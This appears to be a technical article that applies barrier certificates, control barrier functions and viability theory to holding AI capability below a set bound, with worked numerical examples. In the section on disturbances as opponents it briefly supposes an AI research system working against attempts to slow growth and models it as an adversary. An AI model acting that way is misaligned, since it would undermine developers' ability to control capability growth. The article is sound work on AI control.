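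If capability never falls, no policy can make the system robustly safe, because a constant upward disturbance eventually pushes capability past the bound, however far below it starts. The converse theorems based on robustness therefore do not apply.

The system in the resource example is safe, but it has no strict certificate. The trajectory approaches the state I = 150, R = 0, so B is at most zero there, while B is positive at I = 161, R = 0. B must therefore pass through zero somewhere between these two states. Every state between them is an equilibrium, so dB/dt is zero at that point, whereas a strict certificate requires it to be negative. The only certificates are non-strict ones, such as I + R − 160.

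The problem is easier when the guarantee only has to last for a limited period. Suppose that an unknown effect adds at most 0.1 points a month to growth in the resource example, and that the guarantee has to last 60 months. The effect can add at most 6 points in that time, and there are 10 to spare. The function B = I + R − 160 + 0.1 · (60 − t) proves that the bound holds, because B is −4 at the start, never increases, and is positive at every forbidden state up to month 60.

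### Bounding the probability of a crossing

When a disturbance has no firm upper limit, the worst case is nearly always a crossing. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) introduced certificates that bound the probability of a crossing instead. In these certificates, B is never negative, is at least 1 at every forbidden state, and has an expected future value no higher than its present value. A random quantity with this last property, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game, is called a supermartingale.

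The probability of ever reaching the forbidden set is then at most B(x₀), the value at the starting state. To see why, imagine stopping the process when B first reaches 1. Its expected value is still at most B(x₀), but it is also at least 1 times the probability of stopping, so that probability cannot exceed B(x₀). For capability with random noise of size σ, the condition on the expected value reads

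F · B′ + ½σ² · B″ ≤ 0,

where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of B with respect to I. The noise term is there because, if B curves upwards, random rises in capability add more to B than equal falls take away.

How tight the bound is depends on what the developer knows about the randomness. Suppose that each unit of the exhaustible resource yields one point on average, and that capability never falls below 100. Then B = (I + R − 100)/60 is a valid certificate, and it bounds the probability of reaching 160 by 50/60, or about 0.83. The developer cannot prove a tighter bound from the average alone, because the whole resource might yield 60 points with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. The average would still be 50, and the probability of reaching 160 would equal the bound.

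Now suppose that the developer uses the 50 units one at a time and that each independently yields 0 or 2 points with equal probability. The function B = 1.5^((I − 160)/2) · 1.25^R keeps the same expected value at every step and starts at 0.37. The true probability of reaching 160 is about 0.10, so even this certificate overstates the risk more than threefold.

The supermartingale condition can be too demanding for a system that keeps drifting upwards. If the expected value of B rises by at most c a month, then B + c · (T − t) does not rise in expectation before month T. Its starting value therefore bounds the probability of a crossing within T months:

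P(crossing by month T) ≤ B(x₀) + cT.

With B(x₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.002 a month, the bound is 0.13 after 60 months, and 0.12 of that comes from the drift. A developer that wanted to keep the bound at or below 0.05 could rely on this certificate for only 20 months. After 495 months, the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out.

Finite-horizon certificates of this kind also have a converse theorem. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that if the system meets its safety requirement with a strict margin, a polynomial certificate exists.

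The probability covers only the region of states that the model describes. Prajna's theorem assumes a bounded region and treats the process as stopped once it leaves that region. If a developer's compute grows beyond the modelled range and capability passes 160 afterwards, the 0.13 does not include that crossing.

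## Control barrier functions: choosing the throttle from the remaining headroom

A barrier certificate is a proof about a policy that somebody has already fixed. A developer that still has to choose its throttle needs to know which settings are acceptable in each state, and a control barrier function (CBF) provides that information. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the definition that most later work uses. Applied to the headroom h = Ī − I, it requires that in every permitted state some available u gives

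dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The function α sets the fastest rate at which headroom may shrink. It must be zero at h = 0 and strictly increasing in h. Capability may therefore grow quickly while it is far below the bound, but the permitted growth falls to zero at the bound, where the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition.

Two simpler rules would also keep capability below the bound. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, the condition for barrier certificates, would close the running model's throttle at once, at I = 100. Nagumo's condition alone would allow full speed until I = 160, then require a sudden stop. Controllers that switch like this at the boundary tend to chatter, or jump rapidly between settings. With α, the throttle closes gradually instead.

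The main theorem is that if h is a CBF, every Lipschitz policy that picks u from the acceptable settings makes the permitted set forward invariant. It requires the growth equations to be Lipschitz and u to enter them linearly. Like Nagumo's boundary check, it also requires h to have a nonzero gradient, which the plain headroom has.

Conversely, if the permitted set is closed and bounded and some policy keeps the system inside it, a suitable α exists. But the set I ≤ Ī is unbounded if the state includes compute, R, with no upper limit. Suppose dI/dt = u · R · (160 − I) and u cannot go below 0.05. Capability that starts below 160 never reaches it, but with one point of headroom the slowest possible growth is 0.05 · R, which exceeds any chosen α(1) when R is large enough. A cap on compute removes this problem.

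### Changing the plan as little as possible

Usually many settings satisfy the inequality. A common way to choose among them is to solve

minimise (u − u_d)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and u_min ≤ u ≤ 1,

where u_d is the setting the developer would have chosen anyway. This is a quadratic program, because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u. Computers solve such programs very quickly. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues mentions a walking robot and scale-model cars whose controllers ran programs of this form 200 to 1,000 times a second. The whole arrangement is known as a safety filter, since it passes acceptable inputs through unchanged and corrects the others.

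With a single throttle, the solution is the lower of u_d and the highest acceptable setting. With two throttles, the program also has to divide the cut between them. Suppose training runs add 8 · u₁ points a month, work on scaffolds adds 4 · u₂, and the developer wants both at full speed. If the headroom is 14 points and α(h) = 0.5h, growth must fall from 12 points a month to 7. The program sets u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.75. It cuts training more because lowering that throttle by a given amount removes more growth.

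In the running model, where dI/dt = 0.1 · u · I and Ī = 160, taking α(h) = 0.5h a month gives

u ≤ 0.5 · (160 − I) / (0.1 · I).

At I = 100 the right-hand side is 3, so the filter does nothing. It first binds at I = 133.3, after 2.9 months at full speed. After that, if the developer always wants full speed, the headroom shrinks by the factor e^(−0.5t), where t is the number of months since the filter first bound. Capability is at 149.3 at 4.7 months from the start, when it would have crossed 160 without the filter. The throttle is at 0.33 two months after the filter first binds and 0.12 after four. Capability approaches 160 but never reaches it, as long as the throttle can close all the way.

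A CBF can often also correct an overshoot, but capability control cannot count on this. Ames and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that if the inequality also holds slightly outside the permitted set, the controller drives the system back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) studied how far this protects against errors in the dynamics in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. At I = 165, the inequality with α(h) = 0.5h would require capability to fall by 2.5 points a month. A throttle on growth can't do that, so an overshoot would be permanent. The headroom is still a CBF on the permitted states, which satisfies the definition in the recent tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*.

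### Growth that the throttle cannot reach

Suppose u_min = 0.05. The developer can then slow growth to no less than 0.5% a month, which is more than the inequality allows when I is above 158.4, so the quadratic program has no solution there. If the developer then holds the throttle at its minimum, capability crosses 160 about two months later, 10.5 months after the start.

A different α changes the date but not the outcome. The table uses α(h) = γh, with the throttle held at 0.05 once the program has no solution.

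| γ, per month | Filter first binds at | No solution above | Crosses 160 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | I = 156.9 | I = 159.8 | 5.3 months |
| 0.5 | I = 133.3 | I = 158.4 | 10.5 months |
| 0.05 | the start | I = 145.5 | 47 months |

No choice of α helps, because α(0) is always zero while growth at the bound is at least 0.8 points a month. Replacing the headroom with another continuously differentiable function that represents the same set would not help either. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) proves that when a set fails in this way, no such function is a valid CBF for any α.

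The developer could try to certify a lower bound such as 150, but capability would still grow by 0.75 points a month there. So the claim I ≤ Ī cannot be certified for all time while the throttle leaves some growth at the bound, unless that growth is known to run out. If the leftover growth can add no more than 5 points in total, a developer that can stop all its other growth at 155 can stay within 160.

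A guarantee for a limited period is also possible. With the throttle at its minimum from the first day, capability takes 94 months to rise from 100 to 160. That is long enough to be useful, but it requires giving up nearly all growth immediately, whereas the filter with γ = 0.5 uses most of the headroom in the first few months.

### When the throttle acts on resources first

A cap on power slows training at once. Other controls take effect only through resources: a limit on new data centres changes how much compute a developer has next year, and the compute then changes how fast capability grows. Let G be the growth, in points a month, that the installed compute produces, and let w be the change in G that the developer chooses:

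dI/dt = G and dG/dt = w.

The headroom now changes at rate −G, which does not contain w. The ordinary inequality therefore cannot be used to choose w, since in any state either every w satisfies it or none does. The headroom has relative degree two, meaning that one has to differentiate it twice before the control w appears.

A high-order CBF does exactly this. It introduces a second function, ψ = dh/dt + α₁(h), and requires dψ/dt ≥ −α₂(ψ). If ψ starts at zero or above, it stays there. Then dh/dt ≥ −α₁(h), so the headroom stays at zero or above as well. With α₁(h) = 0.5h and α₂(ψ) = 0.5ψ, the requirement becomes

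w ≤ 0.25 · h − G.

A developer at I = 100 whose compute produces a steady 10 points per month is unaffected by the filter for two months, until I = 120. The filter then requires it to reduce G, by up to 1.84 points per month each month. If the developer can retire machines only fast enough to reduce G by 1 point per month each month, the program has no solution about two weeks after the filter first acts.

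By then it is far too late. Bringing G from 10 to zero at that pace takes ten months and adds 50 points to I, so the developer had to start braking at I = 110, after one month. The high-order construction failed here because it did not include the limit on w. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues warned that their method for higher relative degree might fail when inputs are limited, and they left the design of CBFs for that case as an open question.

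Where the stopping distance is known, it can go into the function itself. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, gives the formula for an object moving towards a wall: the distance left must be at least v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the strongest available braking. For capability this gives

h_s = 160 − I − G²/(2a).

Braking at the full rate a keeps h_s constant, so the inequality has a solution in every state with h_s ≥ 0. In the example with a = 1, h_s starts at 10, and a filter with α(h_s) = 0.5h_s makes the developer reduce G immediately, by half a point a month every month.

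Ames and colleagues made the same correction for cars. Their first cruise-control filter kept the distance to the car ahead, in metres, to at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. In simulation the car exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration, because nothing in the program limited the wheel force. They then rebuilt the function so that a car within the new safe set could always keep its distance without braking harder than allowed. Their function for keeping a car in its lane has the same form as h_s, with the sideways distance to the edge in place of the headroom.

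Requiring h_s ≥ 0 reduces the set of acceptable states. A developer at I = 120 with G = 10 satisfies I ≤ 160 but has h_s = −10. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats this as normal, because the task prescribes the constraint and nothing ensures that any control can maintain it. Engineers therefore certify a smaller set inside the constraint, and the largest such set is the viability kernel.

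For some policies the smaller set is almost empty. A rule that restricts only the purchase of new machines can keep w at zero but can't make it negative. Even if the rule forbids every purchase from the first day, the installed compute keeps producing 10 points a month, and capability crosses 160 after six months. Such a rule needs a second rule that lets someone switch off existing machines. A developer that can idle its machines immediately has a direct throttle again.

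### Acting only at intervals

The filters so far adjust the throttle continuously. A developer is more likely to evaluate its systems at intervals and keep the throttle fixed in between, while capability grows.

In the running model with α(h) = 0.5h, monthly readings are frequent enough to keep capability below the bound. At I = 133.3 the filter still allows full speed, and a month later capability is at 147.4. With readings every two months, the same rule lets capability grow from 133.3 to 162.9 before the next reading. This exceeds the bound, even though the inequality held when the first reading was taken.

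One remedy is to tighten the CBF condition by a margin. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) sets this margin by bounding how much the condition can change between readings, so that the original inequality holds throughout. With readings two months apart and I = 133.3, the margin lowers the highest acceptable throttle from 1 to 0.47, and capability reaches 146.4 by the next reading.

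Limiting only the headroom that remains at the next reading is less restrictive. Continuous filtering with α(h) = 0.5h would leave at least e^(−1), or 37%, of the headroom after two months. Wang and colleagues describe how to turn any well-behaved α into a discrete condition in this way. In the example, this condition allows a throttle of 0.60, which brings capability to 150.2. Wang and colleagues also caution that a system may be safe at every reading and unsafe in between. Capability that never falls does not have this problem, because it is highest at the end of each interval.

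The margin depends on knowing the fastest possible growth between readings. If better algorithms doubled the growth rate to 20% a month just after a reading at I = 133.3, capability would reach about 169 by the next reading, even with the throttle at 0.60.

### Releases as steps

The discrete condition is also the right one for capability that jumps with each new model. Its usual form, which appears for instance in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), is

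h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

where k counts the steps. Here γ is the largest fraction of the headroom that one step may use, instead of a rate per month. The proof takes one line, given in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025): after k steps the headroom is at least (1 − γ)^k times what it was at the start, so it can't be negative. The argument involves no derivatives and therefore needs neither the gradient condition nor a Lipschitz policy.

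A release that raises capability by s points leaves a headroom of h − s, so the condition allows it only if h ≥ s/γ. The developer can always satisfy the condition by releasing nothing, as long as capability does not grow between releases.

In Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, the largest step on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 6.03 points, from OpenAI's o1-mini (136.64) to o1 (142.67). With γ = 0.5, a developer that expects steps of up to this size needs 12.1 points of headroom before each release, or about ten months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the frontier. If it chose γ = 1 instead, 6.03 points of headroom would be enough to stay within the bound, but a single release could use all of it.

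For example, if the bound had been 155 when o1 set its record, the headroom would have been 12.3 points, and the condition would have allowed one more step of 6.03 points. After that, the largest acceptable step would have been 3.2 points. If the developer had taken that full step, the next could have been at most 1.6 points.

All of this assumes that a release can add at most 6.03, which nobody has proved. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index has changed hands only 17 times since February 2024. Even if future steps resemble past ones, with their sizes in random order, the next step has a 1 in 18 chance of exceeding the largest of those 17, and the chance that at least one of the next 17 exceeds it is one half.

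The frontier's steps also understate those of individual developers. OpenAI's o3 scored 4.4 points more than o1, but the table splits this gain into steps of 2.0 and 2.4 because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record in between. A developer can make its steps larger by training a model longer or skipping a release. Scores also change slightly when Epoch AI re-estimates the index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, puts o1 at 142.3.

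A certificate would need an envelope, an upper limit on the gain from one training run that follows from something the developer controls, such as the amount of compute used. Measuring the new model before release can't replace the envelope if I is the capability of the developer's best model, because I has already risen by the time training ends. The developer must therefore be able to bound the gain before the run begins.

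### Faults of the filters, and their remedies

A quadratic program can have no solution because of the system itself or because of the chosen h and α. *On the Degree of Safety* recommends testing first whether any control can keep the system in the set, and only then whether h and α allow it. The throttle with a minimum of 0.05 fails the first test. A system with the growth law dI/dt = u · (160 − I) and a minimum throttle of 0.3 passes it, because capability stays below 160 at every setting. But with α(h) = 0.1h, the program has no solution at any positive headroom. Changing α(h) to 0.3h gives it one. Several variants of the method, including adaptive, optimal-decay and rate-tunable CBFs, adjust the condition for the same purpose.

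Making α steeper does not always solve the problem. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) found that, for linear systems with one quadratic barrier function and unlimited inputs, if the condition fails somewhere for one positive value of γ, it fails for all of them. With limited inputs, a steeper α can even cause the condition to fail. Kim explains that it lets the system approach the boundary fast and then requires more braking than the inputs can deliver.

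Constraints that can each be satisfied alone can still conflict. Suppose that a developer adds a commercial requirement, u ≥ 0.3, to the running model with γ = 0.5 and a throttle that can close. Above I = 150.9 the safety condition requires a throttle below 0.3, so no setting meets both. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues handles such conflicts by letting the program violate the performance requirement, with a penalty, while safety stays strict. Here the developer would accept slower growth than it wanted. If both constraints concern safety, for instance bounds on two different capabilities that share a throttle, relaxing either one gives up its certificate. The developer then has to prove that some throttle setting satisfies both constraints in every state, which testing each one separately cannot establish.

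A filter can also bring the system to rest in the wrong place, as *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows. A robot whose goal lies directly behind an obstacle may stop in front of it, because the filter cancels the robot's motion towards the goal there. For linear systems, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which this happens and conditions under which part of the state grows without limit, so engineers can check a design beforehand.

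The filter is meant to bring capability to rest just below the bound. The greater worry is that another part of the state will grow without limit. If compute raises the growth rate c by 5% a month while the filter holds capability near 160, then after two years capability at the bound would grow by 53 points a month at full throttle, compared with 16 at the start. A throttle that leaks 1% of full speed would then let through about half a point a month. A second constraint, on compute, would prevent this build-up.

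Another mistake, which Kim describes as recurring, is to skip the proof. He calls a function a candidate until someone has shown that the inequality has a solution everywhere in the claimed safe set, under the real limits on the inputs. Applying the theorem to a candidate assumes that a safe control exists, which is what had to be proved. Even a million successful trials are no substitute for the proof. Neither is a penalty for unsafe behaviour, since the system may still behave unsafely if the reward outweighs the penalty. A tax on growth near Ī would have the same weakness, because a developer could pay it and keep growing.

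Kim also objects to demonstrations on systems that would be safe anyway. A robot that stands still whenever its input is zero can avoid a fixed wall without a sophisticated certificate. The running model is a similar case when its throttle can close fully. Any rule that stops growth before 160 is then safe, and the CBF only makes the stop gradual. If the minimum throttle is above zero, the same model has no CBF for the bound. The method therefore contributes most in cases between these two, such as when the developer can stop growth only after a delay and must calculate how early to begin.

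## Viability kernels: from which states the bound can still be held

Whether a developer at I = 120 can still stay below 160 depends on how fast it is growing and how quickly it can slow down. Each certificate described so far covers a set of safe states but may miss others. The viability kernel is the set of all safe states, meaning those from which some policy keeps the developer within the bound forever.

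The kernel is the central object of viability theory, which dates from 1976. Aubin (2008), in *Ockham's razor*, explains that the theory began as a mathematical translation of the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became the set of all courses a system can take from its present state, and necessity became the constraints it must satisfy at every moment. Aubin had in mind living systems and economies, whose equations are poorly known. Viability only requires the system to stay within its constraints. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, contrast this with optimal control, which requires a decision-maker who knows the future and chooses the best course at the outset.

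### Some trajectory or every trajectory

An ordinary differential equation gives each state one velocity. A differential inclusion gives each state a set of possible velocities:

dx/dt ∈ F(x).

In the running model with a throttle between 0 and 1, F contains every growth rate from 0 to 10 points a month when I = 100. The inclusion does not specify who or what selects the rate. Aubin therefore distinguishes controls, which a decision-maker selects, from "tyches", disturbances that nobody can influence.

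If the developer selects the rate, the permitted set only has to be viable, because one trajectory that stays inside is enough, but if nobody controls the rate, the set must be invariant. In this example, the set I ≤ 160 is viable because the developer can close the throttle, but not invariant because the developer can also leave it open.

Aubin et al. (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, define two kernels. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one trajectory stays in the permitted set forever, and the invariance kernel is the set of states from which every trajectory does. In the example, the viability kernel is the whole permitted set, while the invariance kernel contains no state with positive capability. From a state that is only in the viability kernel, whether the bound holds depends on the policy. From a permitted state outside the viability kernel, every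 trajectory crosses the bound in finite time.

### The viability theorem

Nagumo's condition requires the velocity to be tangent to the permitted set. The viability theorem requires only that at least one of the available velocities be tangent. Aubin and Frankowska (1992), in *Set-Valued Analysis, Viability Theory and Partial Differential Inclusions*, state it for a closed set K under four assumptions:

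- The velocity f(x, u) depends continuously on the state and the input.
- The pairs of states and allowed inputs form a closed set.
- The velocities available at each state form a convex set, so any mixture of two available velocities is also available.
- Velocities and inputs grow at most in proportion to the size of the state, plus a constant.

K is then viable if and only if every state in K has at least one allowed input whose velocity is tangent to K. The regulation map R(x) gives these inputs for each state x, and any trajectory that stays in K uses only these inputs, except perhaps at a set of times with total length zero. If K is not viable, it still has a largest closed viable subset, called the viability kernel, which may be empty. Because the kernel is closed, a developer whose state is exactly on its edge can still hold the bound.

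A throttle with only on and off settings violates the convexity assumption. Aubin et al. illustrate the problem with a system that moves right at speed 1 when left of a point c, moves left at speed 1 when right of c, and can do either at c. No trajectory can start at c, because the system would have to move away from c, but on either side it can only move toward c. Allowing the velocities in between, including zero, lets the system rest at c.

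This restriction matters less in practice than it seems. Aubin and Cellina give a relaxation theorem for systems whose velocity sets satisfy a Lipschitz condition. Over a limited period, trajectories that use only the original velocities can come as close as desired to trajectories that use mixtures of them. Capability therefore grows almost exactly the same way whether a developer trains on alternate days or continuously at half throttle. A developer that alternates should still leave a small margin below the bound, because its trajectory may slightly exceed the bound where the half-throttle trajectory only touches it.

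The regulation map for the running model allows every setting from 0 to 1 below 160, but only 0 at 160. Aubin and Frankowska point out that inequality constraints cause this kind of sudden change, which makes it hard to derive a well-behaved policy from the map. To fix this, they limit how fast the input can change and treat the input as part of the state. Such a limit is also realistic for a developer.

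### How early to begin slowing

Let v be the speed of growth in points a month, so that dI/dt = v, and suppose that the developer can cut v by at most r points a month each month. The previous section used the resulting stopping distance to build a barrier function. It also determines the kernel, including the effect of a delay:

1. If cuts take effect τ months after the developer orders them, capability rises by vτ in the meantime.
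2. Cutting at the full rate then brings growth to zero in another v/r months.
3. The average speed during those months is v/2, so capability rises by a further v²/(2r).
4. No policy can do better, because none can cut earlier or faster.

The kernel is therefore the set of states with

I + vτ + v²/(2r) ≤ Ī.

With v = 1.25, r = 0.1 and τ = 3, capability rises by 3.75 points during the delay and by 7.8 during the slowdown, so slowing must begin 11.6 points below the bound. This value of v equals 15 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the frontier on its index. If the bound were 160 on that index, a developer growing at this speed would have to begin slowing at 148.4. If it waited until its best model matched GPT-5, which scores 150, it would end 1.6 points above the bound.

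| v, points a month | r, points a month each month | τ, months | Slowing must begin | Growth stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.1 | 3 | 11.6 points below Ī | 15.5 months |
| 1.25 | 0.1 | 6 | 15.3 points below Ī | 18.5 months |
| 1.25 | 0.05 | 3 | 19.4 points below Ī | 28 months |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 38.8 points below Ī | 28 months |

Doubling the speed more than triples the distance, because the formula includes v squared. The formula assumes that the developer has no earlier cuts under way and that growth does not accelerate on its own.

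If growth does accelerate by itself, the developer has to begin earlier. Aubin and Frankowska calculate the kernel for such a system, in which consumption of a scarce good grows in proportion to itself and a rising price slows it:

dx/dt = ax − u, with |du/dt| ≤ c and 0 ≤ x ≤ b.

The same equations can describe capability if x is I and u is a brake, measured in points a month. A developer that has not yet applied the brake must start by the time capability reaches

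(c/a²) · (1 − e^(−a²b/c)).

With a = 0.1, b = 160 and c = 2, braking must start by a capability of 110.1, which a developer now at 100 reaches in about one month. The brake then takes eight months to rise to 16 points a month, and growth stops at 160. The formula v²/(2r) would give a stopping distance of 30 points instead of 50, because it ignores how growth speeds up as capability rises. If the brake can rise only half as fast (c = 1), braking must start by 79.8, so a developer at 100 is outside the kernel.

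Aubin and Frankowska also describe a policy that changes the input as late and as slowly as the kernel allows. Here, that policy leaves the brake at zero until capability reaches 110.1 and then applies it at the maximum rate. This leaves no margin for error. If a is actually 0.11, the developer should have started at 102.5, and starting at 110.1 takes capability past 160.

### When the kernel is empty

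If growth never falls below some positive value, capability eventually crosses any bound, as happened in the running model with a minimum throttle of 0.05. The kernel is then empty, and Aubin calls the permitted set a repeller.

An arbitrarily small amount of leftover growth can empty a kernel that would otherwise contain every state at rest. Yet with 60 points of headroom, a developer that immediately reduced growth to 0.05 points a month would stay below the bound for 100 years. A kernel for a limited period is more informative in such cases. For example, if the developer in the first row of the table can reduce growth only to 0.1 points a month and wants to stay below the bound for ten years, it must begin slowing 22.1 points below the bound instead of 11.6.

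Aubin et al. warn that a simulation cannot verify that a trajectory stays in a set forever, because a computer produces only finitely many time steps. In the running model with the throttle at 0.05, capability that starts at 80 takes 139 months to reach 160, so a ten-year simulation would end before the crossing.

### Disturbances as opponents

In the model so far, growth depends only on the developer's choices. But a rival may publish a method that the developer's staff adopt, or somebody may find a better training algorithm. An AI system that does part of the research may also work against attempts to slow growth. Viability theory can treat all of these as an opponent that chooses the disturbance d to push capability past the bound.

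The discriminating kernel contains the states from which the controller can stay in the permitted set whatever d the opponent chooses, if the controller can respond to d as it occurs. Aubin et al. define a similar set, the guaranteed viability kernel, for which a single policy has to work against every disturbance. In the braking model the two kernels are the same, because full braking is the best response to every disturbance.

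Suppose the opponent can raise v by up to 0.05 each month. During the three-month delay, v rises from 1.25 to 1.4 and capability gains 4.0 points. Full braking then reduces v by only 0.05 a month, so growth takes another 28 months to stop and adds 19.6 points. The developer must therefore begin slowing 23.6 points below the bound, about twice as far as without the opponent. If the opponent can raise v by 0.1 a month, full braking only cancels that increase, and the opponent can keep existing growth going indefinitely.

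An unforeseen algorithmic advance may instead come as a jump. If one advance of up to 5 points can occur at any time, the developer needs 5 extra points of headroom, or 16.6 in total. If such advances can recur without limit, the kernel is empty.

This method requires only a limit on how much an AI system could do, not a prediction of what it would try to do. That limit is hard to establish, and it may rise with capability. The calculation is very cautious if the disturbances are accidental. In the example, the developer gives up 12 points of headroom, or nearly ten months of growth at the original speed, to guard against an opponent that pushes as hard as possible every month.

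### Computing a kernel

Few systems have a kernel that can be written as a formula. Patrick Saint-Pierre devised an algorithm that finds the kernel by elimination. It replaces time with discrete steps and the state space with a grid. It starts with all permitted grid points and repeatedly removes every point from which no input leads to a remaining point, stopping when no more can be removed. The remaining points form the kernel of the discrete system.

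For example, suppose capability is a whole number from 0 to 10, the bound is 10, and speed v is a whole number from 0 to 3. Each month capability first rises by v, and the developer can then reduce v by 1. The table gives the highest capability at each speed from which the bound can still be held.

| Speed v | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
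| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Round 1 removes the states that cross the bound in the next month, and later rounds remove those that must pass through states already removed. The fourth round removes nothing, so the algorithm stops. If the speed v could not fall below 1, the highest remaining capability at v = 1 would drop by one each round until no states were left.

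The result depends on how time is discretised. If v fell before capability rose each month, a developer at speed 3 could wait until 3 points below the bound to begin braking, instead of 6. But braking requires 4.5 points in continuous time, so this version would classify as safe some states from which capability crosses the bound. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns of this problem in existing grid algorithms for viability kernels. These algorithms guarantee the correct answer only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid.

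*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) avoids the problem for miniature race cars by allowing for the grid's worst-case rounding error. The resulting discriminating kernel lies inside the true viability kernel, but approximates it closely only on a fine grid. The two finest grids compared in the paper have about 66 million and 157 million points. Only about 35% of the permitted grid points belonged to the computed viability kernel, so from most positions on the track a car was bound to leave the track.

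Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a margin for each state as well as a yes or no. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, traces it to the theory of differential games, in which two players with opposite aims steer the same system. The value V(x) is the smallest headroom that will ever occur on the trajectory from x if the controller tries to make it as large as possible and the opponent tries to make it as small as possible. The states with V ≥ 0 form the kernel. In the braking model without an opponent,

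V = Ī − I − vτ − v²/(2r).

At I = 140, with the bound at 160 and the other values from the first row of the earlier table, V is 8.4 points. In general, V satisfies

min{ h(x) − V(x), max over u of min over d of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d) } = 0,

where ∇V is the gradient of V. V can never exceed the present headroom h. Wherever it is smaller, the best control against the worst disturbance keeps V constant. Solvers usually start with V = h and work backwards in time, which lowers V at states where a future loss of headroom is unavoidable.

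Both methods become impractical when the state has more than a few variables. With 100 grid values for each variable, five variables require 10 billion points, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes a point, and a sixth raises this to 4 terabytes. Aubin et al. put the practical limit for Saint-Pierre's algorithm at four or five variables, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at five or six for Hamilton–Jacobi solvers. Capability and the four resources that Jafari and colleagues track make five variables. A delay adds more, because the state must then include every cut that has been ordered but has not yet taken effect.

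*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) uses DeepReach, which replaces the grid with a neural network. The network makes larger problems tractable but only approximates V, so its results need a separate safety guarantee.

Simple growth models may not need a grid. If slower growth is always safer, full braking is the best policy in every state. Simulating one trajectory with full braking and the strongest disturbance is then enough to test whether the bound can be held from a given state, however many variables the state has.

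### How much of the kernel a control barrier function covers

The safe set of a valid CBF lies inside the viability kernel. The CBF guarantees that from every state in its safe set, some policy keeps the system in the set. Since I ≤ Ī throughout the set, each of these states belongs to the kernel by definition. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) makes this a requirement, so a candidate whose safe set extends outside the kernel is not a valid CBF.

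The safe set may be much smaller than the kernel. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that this is often the case when engineers design the function by hand. Suppose that a developer's speed never exceeds 1.25, that r = 0.1, and that there is no delay. A simple rule is to keep headroom equal to at least 12.5 months of growth at the current speed:

h = 160 − I − 12.5 · v.

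This is a valid CBF because full braking does not reduce h at any speed up to 1.25. A multiple smaller than 12.5 would fail at the top speed. At v = 1.25, this CBF requires 15.6 points of headroom, while the kernel requires only 7.8. At v = 0.5, it requires 6.25 points, five times as many as the kernel.

A developer may therefore still be able to hold the bound when a state fails a CBF's test. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) explains that from a state outside the safe set but inside the kernel, the system may return to safety or cross into the forbidden set, depending on the control. A rule based only on current headroom can miss real danger and can also intervene when there is none. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that for robots, such a rule may accept states that lead to a collision and interfere with robots that were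 never in danger.

A single CBF can sometimes cover the whole kernel. The function h_s from the previous section does so for braking without a delay, and *Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives conditions under which a value function can be turned into a CBF for the full kernel. This is not always possible, because a CBF must be differentiable and the kernel may have a shape that no suitable differentiable function describes.

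### A minimum as well as a maximum

A developer may also need a minimum level of capability, below which its systems are not worth running. The permitted states then satisfy I_min ≤ I ≤ Ī, and full braking is no longer always safe. Aubin and Frankowska's model already has a lower limit of zero, and braking too hard for too long can take the system below it.

Suppose the minimum is 140 and the bound is 160, with a = 0.1 and c = 2 as before. Capability can fall in this model, as it can when a developer cuts inference compute. At I = 150, the brake must be between 9.3 and 20.7 points a month. With less braking, capability is rising by more than 5.7 points a month and will pass 160 before the brake can stop it. With more braking, capability is falling by more than 5.7 points a month and will drop below 140 before the developer can release the brake.

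Even a narrow band contains viable states, because the developer can hold capability at any level in it by setting the brake to exactly 0.1 · I. But a minimum that rises over time can leave no viable state. If customers expect at least 120 today and one point more every month, the minimum passes the upper limit of 160 after 40 months, and from then on no level of capability satisfies both limits. Requiring capability to grow by a fixed amount each month has the same result.

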